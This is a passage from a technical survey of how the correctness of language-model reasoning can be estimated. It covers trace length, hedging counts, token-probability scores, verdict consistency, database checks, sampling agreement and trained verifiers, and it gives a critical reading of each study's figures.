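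Wrong answers have longer traces partly because hard questions need more steps and also produce more errors. But Devic and colleagues took 10,000 mathematics problems that GPT-4o had sorted by difficulty and found that length still predicted errors among problems of the same level. GPT-4o's ratings are only a rough guide to what another model finds hard, so difficulty may explain more than this test suggests.

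Another possible cause is the training algorithm. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, divides the reward or penalty for each attempt by the attempt's length. A long wrong answer therefore receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one, which could train the model to write longer answers when it is wrong. To test this, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model with GRPO and, separately, with a variant that omits the division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with the variant. The division therefore isn't necessary for the effect, though both gains were small.

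Devic and colleagues favour an explanation based on "forking tokens", the points in a trace where the model gives substantial probability to several different continuations. Words such as "maybe" and "wait" often occur there. Earlier research found that reasoning training makes the model's choices at these points more varied. An unsure reasoning model would then explore more alternatives and write a longer trace, whereas the length of a chat model's output would depend more on other things.

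The evidence for this is suggestive. The number of forking tokens was strongly correlated with trace length in the reasoning models (median rank correlation above 0.8), and less strongly in the chat model. For OpenThinker2, counting the 50 most uncertain tokens gave an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.728 for length. But a longer text contains more of almost any common word, so the correlation doesn't show that forks make traces long. Counting forking tokens per thousand tokens would be a better test.

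All the models came from the Qwen family. Length was less informative on very hard questions, where the models got most answers wrong.

### Doubts and the checks that follow them

A long trace may contain many doubts that the model never resolved, or it may contain careful checking. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, try to separate the two with the hedge-to-verify ratio:

HVR = h / (v + 1)

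Here h is the number of hedges, such as "perhaps" or "not sure", and v is the number of phrases that signal checking, such as "let me check" or "substitute back". With six hedges, the ratio is 2 if there are two checks and 0.5 if there are eleven. The full SelfDoubt score puts the ratio and the stated confidence on a common scale, then subtracts the ratio from the confidence.

Models differ in how they express doubt, so each needs its own word lists. Pandey and colleagues asked several language models for typical hedging and checking words and kept the ones that most of them agreed on. They then collected phrases of up to three words that appeared in at least 9 of 90 traces from the model under study. Using an embedding model, which represents the meaning of a phrase as a list of numbers, they measured whether each phrase was closer to the hedging words or to the checking words. They dropped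 phrases that were not clearly closer to either group. These steps use no labelled answers, but the researchers set the cutoffs for each model by inspecting the results.

They tested seven reasoning models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Four models showed their full traces, and three commercial ones showed only summaries.

| Score | AUROC, all | AUROC, full traces | AUROC, summaries |
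|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDoubt | 0.790 | 0.798 | 0.778 |
| Length and stated confidence | 0.775 | 0.766 | 0.788 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio alone | 0.751 | 0.767 | 0.729 |
| Stated confidence alone | 0.745 | 0.748 | 0.742 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.741 | 0.757 | 0.720 |
| Length alone | 0.696 | 0.674 | 0.726 |

SelfDoubt clearly beat semantic entropy with about a tenth of the compute. It also significantly beat the simpler combination of length and stated confidence on full traces, but its overall lead was not statistically significant. On summaries, the simpler combination ranked answers slightly better, but that difference was not significant either.

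The most useful result is that answers whose traces contained no hedges were right 96.1% of the time, compared with about 80% for all answers. This group made up 1,384 of the 5,455 answers. It included more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers, and 98.1% of those were right. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced only seven such answers, of which four were right.

Pandey and colleagues examined the 54 hedge-free answers marked wrong and concluded that only 8 were clearly the model's fault. The others involved faulty answer keys, formatting mismatches or ambiguous questions. They therefore estimated the true accuracy at 99.4%. That is probably too high, because they didn't check the 1,330 answers marked right for grading mistakes.

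The method could fail if a developer trains a model to sound more decisive or a prompt discourages words like "maybe", because hedges would then disappear from wrong answers as well. Pandey and colleagues did not test this, or questions without answer options.

### Token probabilities along the trace

Word counts depend on how a model expresses doubt, but its token probabilities can reveal uncertainty that never appears in the text. DeepConf, a method for weighting sampled answers, assigns a confidence score to each position i in the trace:

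cᵢ = −(1/k) × Σⱼ log Pᵢ(j), with j running from 1 to k

Pᵢ(j) is the probability of the j-th most likely token at position i, and k is usually 20. The score is higher when the model is more certain. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31, because the unlikely second token has a very negative logarithm. One of DeepConf's whole-trace scores averages these values over the last 2,048 tokens.

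Averaging a trace's DeepConf values discards their order. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained a small neural network, NeuralConf, on the whole sequence instead. The network receives only these values, not the question, the text or the answer, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. For each benchmark, the researchers used 600 questions for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing, with 128 traces per question from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1-Distill.

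NeuralConf separated right traces from wrong ones better than the average did at every length tested, on school mathematics, competition mathematics and science exam questions. Values near the end of the trace were the most informative. This is plausible because by then the model has either settled on an answer or failed to.

The practical benefit was small. When Liu and colleagues used the scores to weight votes among the 128 answers to each question, accuracy rose from the 93.3% of a simple majority vote to 94.1% on school mathematics, and from 81.7% to 82.4% on the exam questions, or about two more correct answers out of 300 in each case. On ReClor, a set of logical reading questions with tempting wrong options, NeuralConf was only slightly better than chance for the small model, though it did much better for a 7-billion-parameter model. Few developers of commercial reasoning models reveal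 the probabilities the method needs.

### Does the verdict fit the analysis?

When a model judges whether a document supports a claim, its written analysis can contradict its verdict. VERDI, which Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, developed at the job-search company Indeed, looks for such contradictions. It works in four steps:

1. The prompt makes the judge list the individual claims, check each against the document, and combine the results into a verdict.
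2. A program labels each step of the analysis as supporting or opposing the verdict, using either keywords or a small language model.
3. The program computes three measures of internal consistency, and counts words, hedges, negations and quotations.
4. A logistic regression, fitted to verdicts labelled right or wrong, turns these seven numbers into a confidence score.

The three measures are

step-verdict alignment = steps that support the verdict / steps that reach a conclusion

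claim-level margin = claims on the majority side / all claims

evidence grounding = share of quoted text that really appears in the document

Suppose a generated profile makes three claims about a job applicant. The judge finds two of them in the applicant's CV but not the third, and correctly rules that the profile is inaccurate. The claim-level margin is 2/3. Only one of the judge's three steps supports the negative verdict, so step-verdict alignment is 1/3. (Qi and colleagues put it at 2/3 in a similar example, which doesn't follow from their formula.) The low value is misleading because one false claim is enough to make the profile inaccurate, so the verdict doesn't contradict the analysis.

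With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, VERDI's AUROC was 0.72 for summaries of news articles, 0.74 for claims checked against Wikipedia (the FEVER dataset) and 0.91 for scientific claims. The probability that GPT-4.1-mini gave to its "yes" or "no" had an AUROC of only 0.37 to 0.52. Almost all of those probabilities were above 0.999. With GPT-5.4-mini, a reasoning model that does not return its probabilities, VERDI's AUROC was 0.66 to 0.80.

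The researchers also tested three Qwen3.5 models with reasoning mode turned off. The answer-token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.32 to 0.49, so wrong verdicts tended to have higher probabilities than right ones. VERDI's AUROCs were 0.56 to 0.70.

That comparison favours VERDI, which used labels to learn whether each measure should raise or lower the score, while the token probabilities were used without that adjustment. On news summaries, the largest Qwen model's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.325. Reversing their ranking would raise it to 0.675, above VERDI's 0.637 on the same verdicts. For the other models, VERDI would still have been ahead, but by a smaller margin.

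It is also unclear how much the contradictions contribute. On FEVER, counting negations such as "not" and "never" gave an AUROC of 0.718, close to the full method's 0.737, while step-verdict alignment alone gave 0.529. Negations are presumably more common when the judge rejects a claim. If the judge is wrong more often with one verdict than the other, the count could predict errors just by revealing the verdict.

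The fitted weights don't always carry over to other material. Weights learned on FEVER had an AUROC of 0.76 on Indeed's own data, but weights learned on Indeed's data had only 0.52 on news summaries. In 59% of the errors on FEVER, at least 80% of the steps in the analysis supported the verdict. The judge had usually misread the evidence and then reasoned consistently from that misreading.

### Checking claims against a database

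Checking claims against an outside source can catch errors that are consistent with the rest of the trace. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) extract claims such as molecular formulas, crystal symmetries and formation energies from a model's text and look them up in reference databases. Their trust score is the share of checked claims that pass.

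Polat and colleagues tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on 528 questions. The trust score had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.093, compared with 0.139 for the models' stated confidence on the same claims. Platt scaling lowered the trust score's ECE to 0.060, but the researchers did not apply it to stated confidence, so only the first two figures can be compared fairly.

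The lookup helps most with obscure substances. Without it, the models gave wrong formulas for 58% of the most recently catalogued compounds and none of the best-known ones.

Checking against a database works only for values the program can extract. In a loop that also corrected the errors it found, the checker caught 82% of the wrong formulas but only 19% of the wrong formation energies. It caught almost none of Claude Haiku 4.5's wrong formulas, because that model writes them with subscript characters that the program couldn't read. The database's reference values can also cause false alarms. An early version of the checker flagged 116 values for band gaps, an electronic property of materials, as errors, but 107 of them were correct experimental results that differed from the database's theoretical values.

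Correct facts don't guarantee a correct answer. On 52 tasks that required a further calculation or comparison, using a program to check the individual facts did not improve the final answers. Most of the claims it flagged were incidental, and it didn't check the arithmetic that followed. Accuracy rose from 83% to 90% when the program also computed the final quantity.

### Predicting the answer to an altered question

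Mathematics problems rarely have a database to consult, but researchers can test whether a trace describes the method the model actually follows. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) turns the equations in a trace into a small program, changes one number in the question, and runs the program to predict the new answer. The model then answers the altered question. The test supports the trace if the model's answer matches the prediction and refutes the trace if it doesn't.

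In one example, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The right answer is $18. The model computed 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. Every equation is true, but the first step multiplies the eggs laid by the eggs eaten, which makes no sense. When Hegde raised the price to $5, the program predicted 5 × 41 = 205 but the model answered 450, a mismatch that counts against the trace.

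Hegde ran this test on LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a weak chat model from 2023, using school math problems from GSM8K. About two-thirds of the model's wrong traces contained no false equation, so checking the arithmetic alone could not catch them. Of the 1,319 questions, 847 were suitable for the test and had a readable first answer.

| Result of the test | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
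| Supported | 146 | 95 | 60.6% |
| Refuted | 122 | 484 | 20.1% |
| All | 268 | 579 | 31.6% |

These counts correspond to an AUROC of 0.69. Support is fairly strong evidence, since it nearly doubles the chance that an answer is right. Refutation is weaker evidence that an answer is wrong, because the test also refuted 45.5% of the right answers. The model solved fewer than 30% of the altered questions, so a mismatch often meant only that it had got the altered question wrong.

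A stronger model should cause fewer false refutations, but it might also apply the same wrong method to both versions of a question, so the test would support a wrong trace. Even with LLaMA-2, this happened for 95 wrong traces. The test has not been tried on current reasoning models, and it doesn't apply to proofs or to questions without numbers.

### Two samples and a stated confidence

Agreement among repeated answers is one of the oldest confidence signals, but every extra sample from a reasoning model means another long trace. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, asked how many samples are worth paying for. They tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. With K samples, the answer is the most common one, with ties broken at random, and the scores are

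SC = share of the K samples that give this answer

VC = average stated confidence of those samples

combined score = ½ SC + ½ VC

If two samples give the same answer, with stated confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, the combined score is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.85 = 0.925. If their answers differ and the chosen one has a stated confidence of 0.9, the score is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.70.

| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Science | Humanities and other |
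|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining agreement between samples with stated confidence gave a higher AUROC with two samples than either signal alone did with eight. The exact weights given to the two signals hardly mattered. The signals ranked answers quite differently when there were few samples and more similarly as samples were added, which may be why adding more samples helped less.

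The large gain from the second sample in mathematics depends heavily on AIME, which supplied only 60 problems but counts for a third of the average. AUROC on AIME rose from 0.664 to 0.895. On the two larger mathematics sets, it rose by 0.07 and 0.09, similar to the gains in science and the humanities.

Del and colleagues also tested untrained judges by having a reasoning model read the whole trace in a second pass and give a confidence score. When simply asked for a score, the judge had AUROCs of 0.704 in mathematics, 0.762 in science and 0.718 in the humanities. Asking for confidence along with the answer gave 0.732, 0.772 and 0.700. Telling the judge to check the validity of each step changed little, except in mathematics, where the AUROC rose to 0.738. These judges were far better than guessing, but they added little to stated confidence, and a second pass can take as much compute as a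 second sample.

The judge told to pay attention to hedging language did worst, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.72. Pandey and colleagues got 0.75 by counting hedges and checks with a program. They used different questions and mostly different models, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a program may be better than a judge at measuring features that can be counted.

### Agreement from a single generation

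Sampling can also happen in advance. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) introduces BASC, a method that trains an estimator to predict how often a model would repeat its answer, so that a user later needs only one response.

For each training question, the model answers twice, and a program records B = 1 if the two answers match and B = 0 if they don't. Let S be the probability that a new sample would match the first answer. One comparison says little about S for a single question, but for any score U computed from the first response,

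E[B | U] = E[S | U].

Among responses with similar scores, the share of answer pairs that match, where each pair answers the same question, estimates the average agreement. Sampling two answers to each of a hundred questions can therefore replace sampling one question many times.

BASC first fits a logistic regression that predicts matches from the model's internal state at the end of its response. It then adjusts the predicted probabilities using isotonic regression on a separate set of questions. The basic version used 400 questions and 800 responses, with no labelled answers. A variant that uses another model's embeddings of the response worked nearly as well, so the method doesn't need access to the answering model's internals.

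The next table gives averages over 36 combinations of model and dataset. The learned version in the table used five answers per question in the first stage.

| Score | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Token probabilities | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Token probabilities, recalibrated on agreement | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| BASC, learned from agreement | 0.084 | 0.159 | 0.708 |
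| Same method, trained on correctness labels | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |

BASC's scores are much better calibrated than stated confidence and rank answers somewhat better. Training the same small estimator on correctness labels instead improved the scores a little more. Neither version ranked answers nearly as well as using 100 samples did.

### Errors that look like knowledge

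A model that has learned something false may state it briefly, without hedging, and repeat it in every sample. Its trace then looks the same as the trace of a model that knows the answer. Zollo and colleagues make this limit explicit for agreement. If C is the confidence score, then

|P(right | C) − C| ≤ |E[S | C] − C| + |P(right | C) − E[S | C]|.

The first term on the right is the error in predicting agreement, and the second is the difference between agreement and correctness. More unlabelled questions can reduce only the first. The second term equals 1 when answers are always the same and always wrong.

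This problem was worse on factual questions than in mathematics. In mathematics, agreement among 100 samples had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, about the same as the estimator trained on correctness labels (0.038). On factual questions, the ECE was 0.144 for agreement and 0.064 for the trained estimator. Labels therefore helped mainly on factual questions, where the models were more likely to agree on wrong answers.

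A model that has never learned a fact may guess differently each time instead of repeating one error. Polat and colleagues expected their models to repeat the same wrong formula for a rare compound, but eight samples usually gave many different formulas, and low agreement identified 86% of those errors. Disagreement can also flag correct answers. For formation energies, Claude Sonnet 5's numbers varied between samples even when its answer was right, so a rule based on disagreement flagged 94% of its correct values.

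Comparing a model's answers with those of other models can expose some errors that the model repeats. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) combined disagreement between models with disagreement among one model's own samples, using five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks with long answers. The combined score ranked answers better than disagreement among one model's samples alone, and disagreement between models reliably flagged failures where a single model's samples agreed. Disagreement between models can't flag a misconception that all the models share, which is a real possibility when they have learned from much the same text.

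## How is a verifier trained to give the probability that an answer is right?

A verifier can learn to give probabilities by training with a proper loss, such as cross-entropy, on a large set of answers labelled right or wrong. Its scores are usually far better calibrated than an untrained judge's. They also tend to rank answers better, though only slightly when the untrained judge is a strong model. The earliest verifiers were built to pick the best of several solutions rather than to give probabilities.

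### Verifiers for ranking solutions

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a verifier on solutions to the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. A model wrote many solutions to each problem and the verifier chose among them, which improved the results (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). A verifier that scores a finished solution is called an outcome reward model. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues trained process reward models, or step-level verifiers, on labels for individual steps.

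Step labels can come from people, as they did in Lightman's work, or from a program that completes the solution many times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) describes both sources. A verifier trained on human labels scores whether the step is correct, while one trained on these counts scores whether the model will go on to reach the right answer.

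If the scores mean that each step is correct, the probability for the whole solution is a product:

P(solution correct) = v₁ × v₂ × … × v_T

Here v_t is the probability that step t is correct, given that all earlier steps are. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) notes that this definition fits the usual training data, in which solutions stop at the first wrong step. Small errors in the step scores build up when the scores are multiplied. If a solution has 20 steps and each has a 97% chance of being correct, the whole solution has a 54% chance of being correct, but a verifier that gives every step 0.99 would estimate 82%. Multiplying the scores also suits reasoning traces poorly, because a reasoning model may make a mistake, notice it and still reach the right answer.

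All of this matters mainly to someone who reads a score as a probability, since choosing the best solution requires only the order of the scores.

### Step-level scores are often too high

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested whether step-level scores match actual success rates. They cut solutions off after each step and had the model finish each partial solution several times. If 6 of 8 continuations reach the right answer, the success rate is 0.75. They compared these rates with scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one of the best small open verifiers at the time.

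| Model that wrote the solutions | MATH500: ECE before / after calibration | AIME: ECE before / after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 / 0.094 | 0.236 / 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.098 / 0.086 | 0.355 / 0.098 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.110 / 0.086 | 0.508 / 0.069 |

Most of the errors were overestimates, and they were larger on the harder competition problems of AIME. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved only 14% of those.

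Temperature scaling and isotonic regression helped with weak models, whose scores were consistently too high, but they generally failed on AIME. Each method applies a single curve to every score, so it can't lower a score of 0.9 on an AIME problem without also lowering the same score on an easier one. Park and colleagues instead replaced the verifier's output layer and trained the new one on partial solutions to 500 other problems. This layer predicts several quantiles of the success rate, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% points. The 10% point is a cautious estimate because the true rate should exceed it nine times out of ten.

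This new layer produced the "after" figures in the table. A low ECE is easy to achieve on AIME when a model solves few of the problems. Llama-3.2-1B solved 0.4% of them, so a verifier that scored every attempt near zero would be almost perfectly calibrated. The four error measures in the comparison don't include AUROC. Another experiment used the new scores to decide how many solutions to generate for each problem, up to a limit of 64. On AIME, this method used more than 90% of the limit with every model, which suggests that nearly every problem had a low score.

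*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) reports the same overestimation a year later. Quantiles learned separately can cross, so that the 90% point falls below the 80% point, and the paper replaces them with one continuous curve. This method substantially improved calibration for verifiers that already ranked solutions reliably.

### Training a model to answer "yes" or "no"

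Xiao and colleagues, whose results appeared briefly in the first section, built a verifier to estimate probabilities from the start. They call it a Generalized Correctness Model. The procedure has five steps:

1. Eight open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, answered questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, in free text.
2. A judge model with access to the answer key labelled each response right or wrong.
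3. The researchers turned about 10,000 responses from each model into training examples. Each contains the name of the model, the question, the response, a request to say whether the response is correct, and the label "yes" or "no".
4. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on all eight sets together, applying cross-entropy only to the final "yes" or "no".
5. To score a new response, the verifier reads the same kind of prompt, and its probability for "yes" is the confidence score.

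The last step is the same as in P(True), so any difference from an untrained P(True) judge of the same size comes from the training. The test used about 3,500 questions for each model. Every training set excluded the same test questions, so the verifier was never trained on another model's answer to a test question.

Cross-entropy rewards an estimator for giving the true probability (see the first section), but good calibration also depended on the batch size, which is the number of examples that training averages over before each update of the weights. In a version trained on one model's answers, the ECE was 0.025 with a batch size of 16, 0.146 with a batch size of 1, and 0.102 with a batch size of 128. The verifier with a batch size of 1 was the best at predicting whether answers were right (81.0%, against 79.2% with a batch size of 16), so it may have ranked answers well even though its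 probabilities were badly off.

### What training adds to prompting

The table compares the verifier with prompted judges on answers from two models. One judge, Qwen3-32B, is four times the size of the verifier.

| Scorer | Llama3.1-8B's answers: ECE / AUROC | Gemma3-27B's answers: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| P(True), untrained | 0.219 / 0.807 | 0.197 / 0.707 |
| Qwen3-32B, stated percentage | 0.161 / 0.833 | 0.166 / 0.725 |
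| Qwen3-32B, with five labelled examples | 0.103 / 0.862 | 0.119 / 0.796 |
| Verifier trained on that model's answers only | 0.017 / 0.857 | 0.037 / 0.811 |
| Verifier trained on eight models' answers | 0.023 / 0.890 | 0.029 / 0.865 |

Training lowered the ECE from around 0.2 to below 0.03. Recalibrating the untrained judge, which the researchers did not do, would have achieved some of that gain. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that the verifier learned to recognise errors. On Llama's answers, the share of right-wrong pairs in which the wrong answer scored higher fell from 19% to 11%. On Gemma's it fell from 29% to 14%, which lets a user accept noticeably more answers at the same error rate.

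P(True) was especially weak on Gemma's answers. When scores above 0.5 counted as "right", it classified 78.9% of the answers correctly. Since 78.8% of Gemma's answers were right, labeling every answer "right" would have been about as accurate. The trained verifier classified 83.6% correctly.

The paper does not make clear which model produced the P(True) scores for Llama's answers. An appendix suggests that Llama did, but elsewhere in the paper Llama's AUROC on its own answers is 0.668 or 0.717, while untrained Qwen3-8B's is 0.819. The table's 0.807 is closer to Qwen3-8B's figure, so the scores probably came from Qwen3-8B. If so, the table gives a clean comparison of the same model before and after training.

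Adding labelled examples to the prompt closed about half of the gap in ranking between the larger judge, Qwen3-32B, and the verifier. For each new response, a program found the five most similar cases in the training set and showed them to the judge with their labels. The judge then reasoned and stated a percentage. Because it uses labels, this judge is not strictly untrained. It took about 2.6 seconds per answer, compared with 0.125 seconds for the verifier. The same examples did not help Qwen3-8B, so a judge may need enough ability to use them.

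A strong judge can come close to the verifier even without examples. When Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, judged its own answers, its P(True) had an AUROC of 0.861 and an ECE of 0.074. The verifier, which was not trained on that model's answers, had an AUROC of 0.877 and an ECE of 0.029. In this case, training made the probabilities much better calibrated but improved the ranking only slightly.

Results were similar on Spider, a test in which models write database queries. A verifier trained on query-writing raised the AUROC from 0.810 to 0.891 for one model and from 0.891 to 0.929 for another, and the ECE fell from about 0.35 to about 0.03. The grading rule probably favours the verifier, because it counts a query as correct only if it matches the reference query, and some queries retrieve the right data without matching. A trained verifier can learn which queries the grader accepts, while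 an untrained judge can only assess whether a query would work.

### How much the written response helps

To find out what the verifier relies on, Xiao and colleagues trained versions that saw less of each case. One saw only the question, another the question and the chosen option (A, B, C or D), and the third the full response. These are the results on Llama3.1-8B's answers:

| What the verifier saw | Trained on one model: AUROC | Trained on eight models: AUROC | Trained on eight models: ECE |
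|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.735 | 0.781 | 0.024 |
| Question and option | 0.810 | 0.852 | 0.034 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 | 0.023 |

The verifier that saw only the question did almost as well as the untrained judge that read the whole response (0.781 against 0.807). It had learned which kinds of question models tend to get wrong. Its scores can help decide which questions need an expert, but they can't help choose between two answers to the same question, because both get the same score. An AUROC calculated over many different questions therefore measures how well a verifier recognises hard questions as well as wrong answers.

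Giving the verifier the chosen option raised its AUROC by 0.07, and giving it the full response raised it by a further 0.04. The researchers attribute the second gain to phrasing, because a model that writes "I believe the answer is 4" may be less confident than one that writes "4". But the full response also contains the explanation and any calculations, and the verifier may have detected mistakes in them. Rewriting every response in the same tone, without changing its content, would help to separate the effects of phrasing and content.

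All three versions were well calibrated, so they differed mainly in how well they ranked answers.

### No advantage in judging one's own answers

Xiao and colleagues found no consistent sign that a model has private information about how sure it was of its own answers. They trained two models of similar size, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, each to predict whether its own answers and the other's were correct.

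| Predictor | Llama's answers: question only / with response | Qwen's answers: question only / with response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.747 / 0.788 | 0.732 / 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 / 0.875 | 0.763 / 0.838 |

With Llama's response visible, Qwen predicted Llama's errors better than Llama did (AUROC 0.875 against 0.788). Qwen got 83.5% of its own exam answers right, compared with Llama's 78.3%, so it is more likely to produce the correct answer and detect that Llama's is different.

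Hiding the response removes most of that advantage, because there is no answer to check. If the models have private information about their own answers, each should then judge its own answers better than the other model does. Qwen did lead on its own answers, by 0.03, but Llama was slightly behind Qwen on Llama's answers. Self-knowledge may still help a little, but it would matter less than the judge's general ability.

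The same was true of untrained judges. When five smaller models judged one another's answers, Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model's answers. It had an AUROC of 0.844 on Mistral-7B's answers, while Mistral-7B had 0.633 on its own. Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-4B both did worse on their own answers than on any other model's. This may be because a model that has learned something false uses it both to answer the question and to judge the answer.

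These experiments test only what a model can express by answering "yes" or "no", so its internal activations may still contain useful information. For prompted judges, the results suggest choosing the strongest judge available rather than the model that wrote the answer. They also explain why one verifier can serve many models. On the exam, the verifier trained on all eight models had an average AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.825 for eight separate verifiers. Part of that lead came from its larger training set. When the researchers trained both kinds of verifier until they stopped improving, Llama3.1-8B's own verifier reached 0.894 and a general verifier reached 0.912.

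### New models and new questions

The general verifier worked well on answers from new models, although the main objection to trained verifiers is that they may work only on material like their training data. Its AUROC was 0.876 on answers from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model absent from its training, compared with 0.853 for a verifier trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers and 0.643 for Phi-3-mini's untrained P(True). The answering model's name also barely matters, since removing it from the training prompts lowered the AUROC of the version that saw only the chosen option from 0.852 to 0.847.

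New kinds of questions were harder for the exam-trained verifier, mainly because its probabilities were miscalibrated. It ranked answers to trivia questions as well as a verifier trained on trivia (AUROC 0.895) and better than untrained P(True) (0.839). After recalibration on 5% of the trivia data, its ECE was also close to the trivia-trained verifier's 0.023. That 5% is roughly 700 labelled answers, far fewer than the 10,000 or so needed to train a verifier for one model.

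Training on both sets at once slightly improved the ranking on each. For Llama's answers, the AUROC rose from 0.890 to 0.898 on the exam and from 0.905 to 0.910 on trivia. But the ECE on trivia worsened from 0.029 to 0.046, so the probabilities still need to be checked after training on mixed data.

Both sets consist largely of factual questions, and a bigger change in the questions can also damage the ranking of answers. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) trained three scorers on Qwen3.5-4B's solutions to school mathematics problems and chose thresholds meant to keep errors among accepted answers at or below 16%. The scorers and thresholds were then applied to StrategyQA, a set of multi-step questions on which the model got 33% wrong. Among accepted answers, 27% to 34% were wrong, depending on the scorer. The worst scorer did no better than accepting answers at random, which recalibration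 can't fix. On ARC-C, a science exam where the model made few mistakes, all three scorers stayed well within the limit.

### One verifier for all models, or one for each?

Xiao and colleagues' success with a shared verifier seems to conflict with the approach of Han and colleagues, whose method, FineCE, trains an estimator for one particular model. Han and colleagues argue that a more advanced model's confidence does not necessarily reflect the uncertainty of the model that is answering.

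The conflict mostly disappears once we distinguish finished answers from unfinished ones. A verifier can judge a finished answer from its text, because the answer is right or wrong whoever wrote it. But the chance that a question or partial solution leads to a right answer depends on which model continues. In Park and colleagues' experiment, for example, Llama-3.2-1B solved 23% of the MATH500 problems and Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 80%, so a verifier that gives both models the same score before they start must be wrong about at least one of them. The raw step-level scores had this problem. The aim was a 99% chance of at least one right answer, which justifies stopping at one attempt only when the score is about 0.99 or more. The raw scores were so high that they led to about one attempt per problem, on average, for every model.

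FineCE sets its training targets by measuring how often its own model answers correctly. For each training question, the model writes k answers with some randomness, and the share that are right becomes the target score. A program also cuts answers short, and the model completes each fragment k times to score it the same way. A finished answer gets a target of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

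Doing this for every fragment would take a lot of compute, because every new completion produces more fragments. If answers are cut at T successive points, the full tree needs k + k² + … + k^(T+1) generations. Han and colleagues group fragments with similar meanings into m clusters and continue only from one representative of each, which reduces the number to k(1 + mT). With 10 samples, 3 clusters and 3 cuts, this method needs 100 generations per question instead of 11,110.

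On GSM8K, FineCE's scores during generation had average AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.78 across three models and ECEs of 0.07 to 0.12. The better of two untrained methods reached AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.68. After the first paragraph of an answer, FineCE's AUROC was 0.66 to 0.74, so its scores give some indication of whether the answer will be right before the model finishes.

A model-specific estimator like FineCE is thus the natural choice for deciding whether a model should continue or start again. For finished answers, a shared verifier has more training data and can score a new model's answers immediately. A small labelled sample from the new model is still useful for checking whether the verifier's probabilities match how often that model is right.

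### Verifiers that reason before they score

Xiao and colleagues' verifier reads a response once and immediately gives a probability, which is fast but leaves no room to work through a long calculation. Evidence of this limit comes from JEV, a commercial service that returns a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared it with GPT-6 Astra set to low reasoning effort. JEV's accuracy was within about two points of GPT-6's when judging chat quality, safety and whether the supplied evidence supported an answer, but 7 to 28 points lower on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles.

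*What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) found the same kind of gap in 23 configurations of similar open models. The models could report what a record contained but couldn't determine whether an intermediate result they were given was correct, and starting from a model trained to reason did not help. A verifier that answers in one pass may therefore do well on trivia and exam questions but still miss errors in long derivations.

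The alternative is a verifier that writes out its own reasoning first. In *Generative Verifiers* (2024), the verifier writes K separate critiques of a solution, and the final score is the average probability of "yes" over them:

score = (1/K) × Σᵢ P("yes" | question, solution, critique i)

Averaging reduces the effect of a mistake in any one critique. But good training critiques are hard to get. The researchers had a model write them and kept those whose verdict matched the label, but a guessed verdict has a 50% chance of matching, so they kept many poor critiques.

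Reinforcement learning does not need model critiques, because it rewards the verifier based on its final verdict, regardless of the reasoning behind it. *Heimdall* (2025) describes a verifier trained this way on competition mathematics. Its accuracy rose with longer reasoning and with repeated checks. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) covers several other verifiers trained with reinforcement learning.

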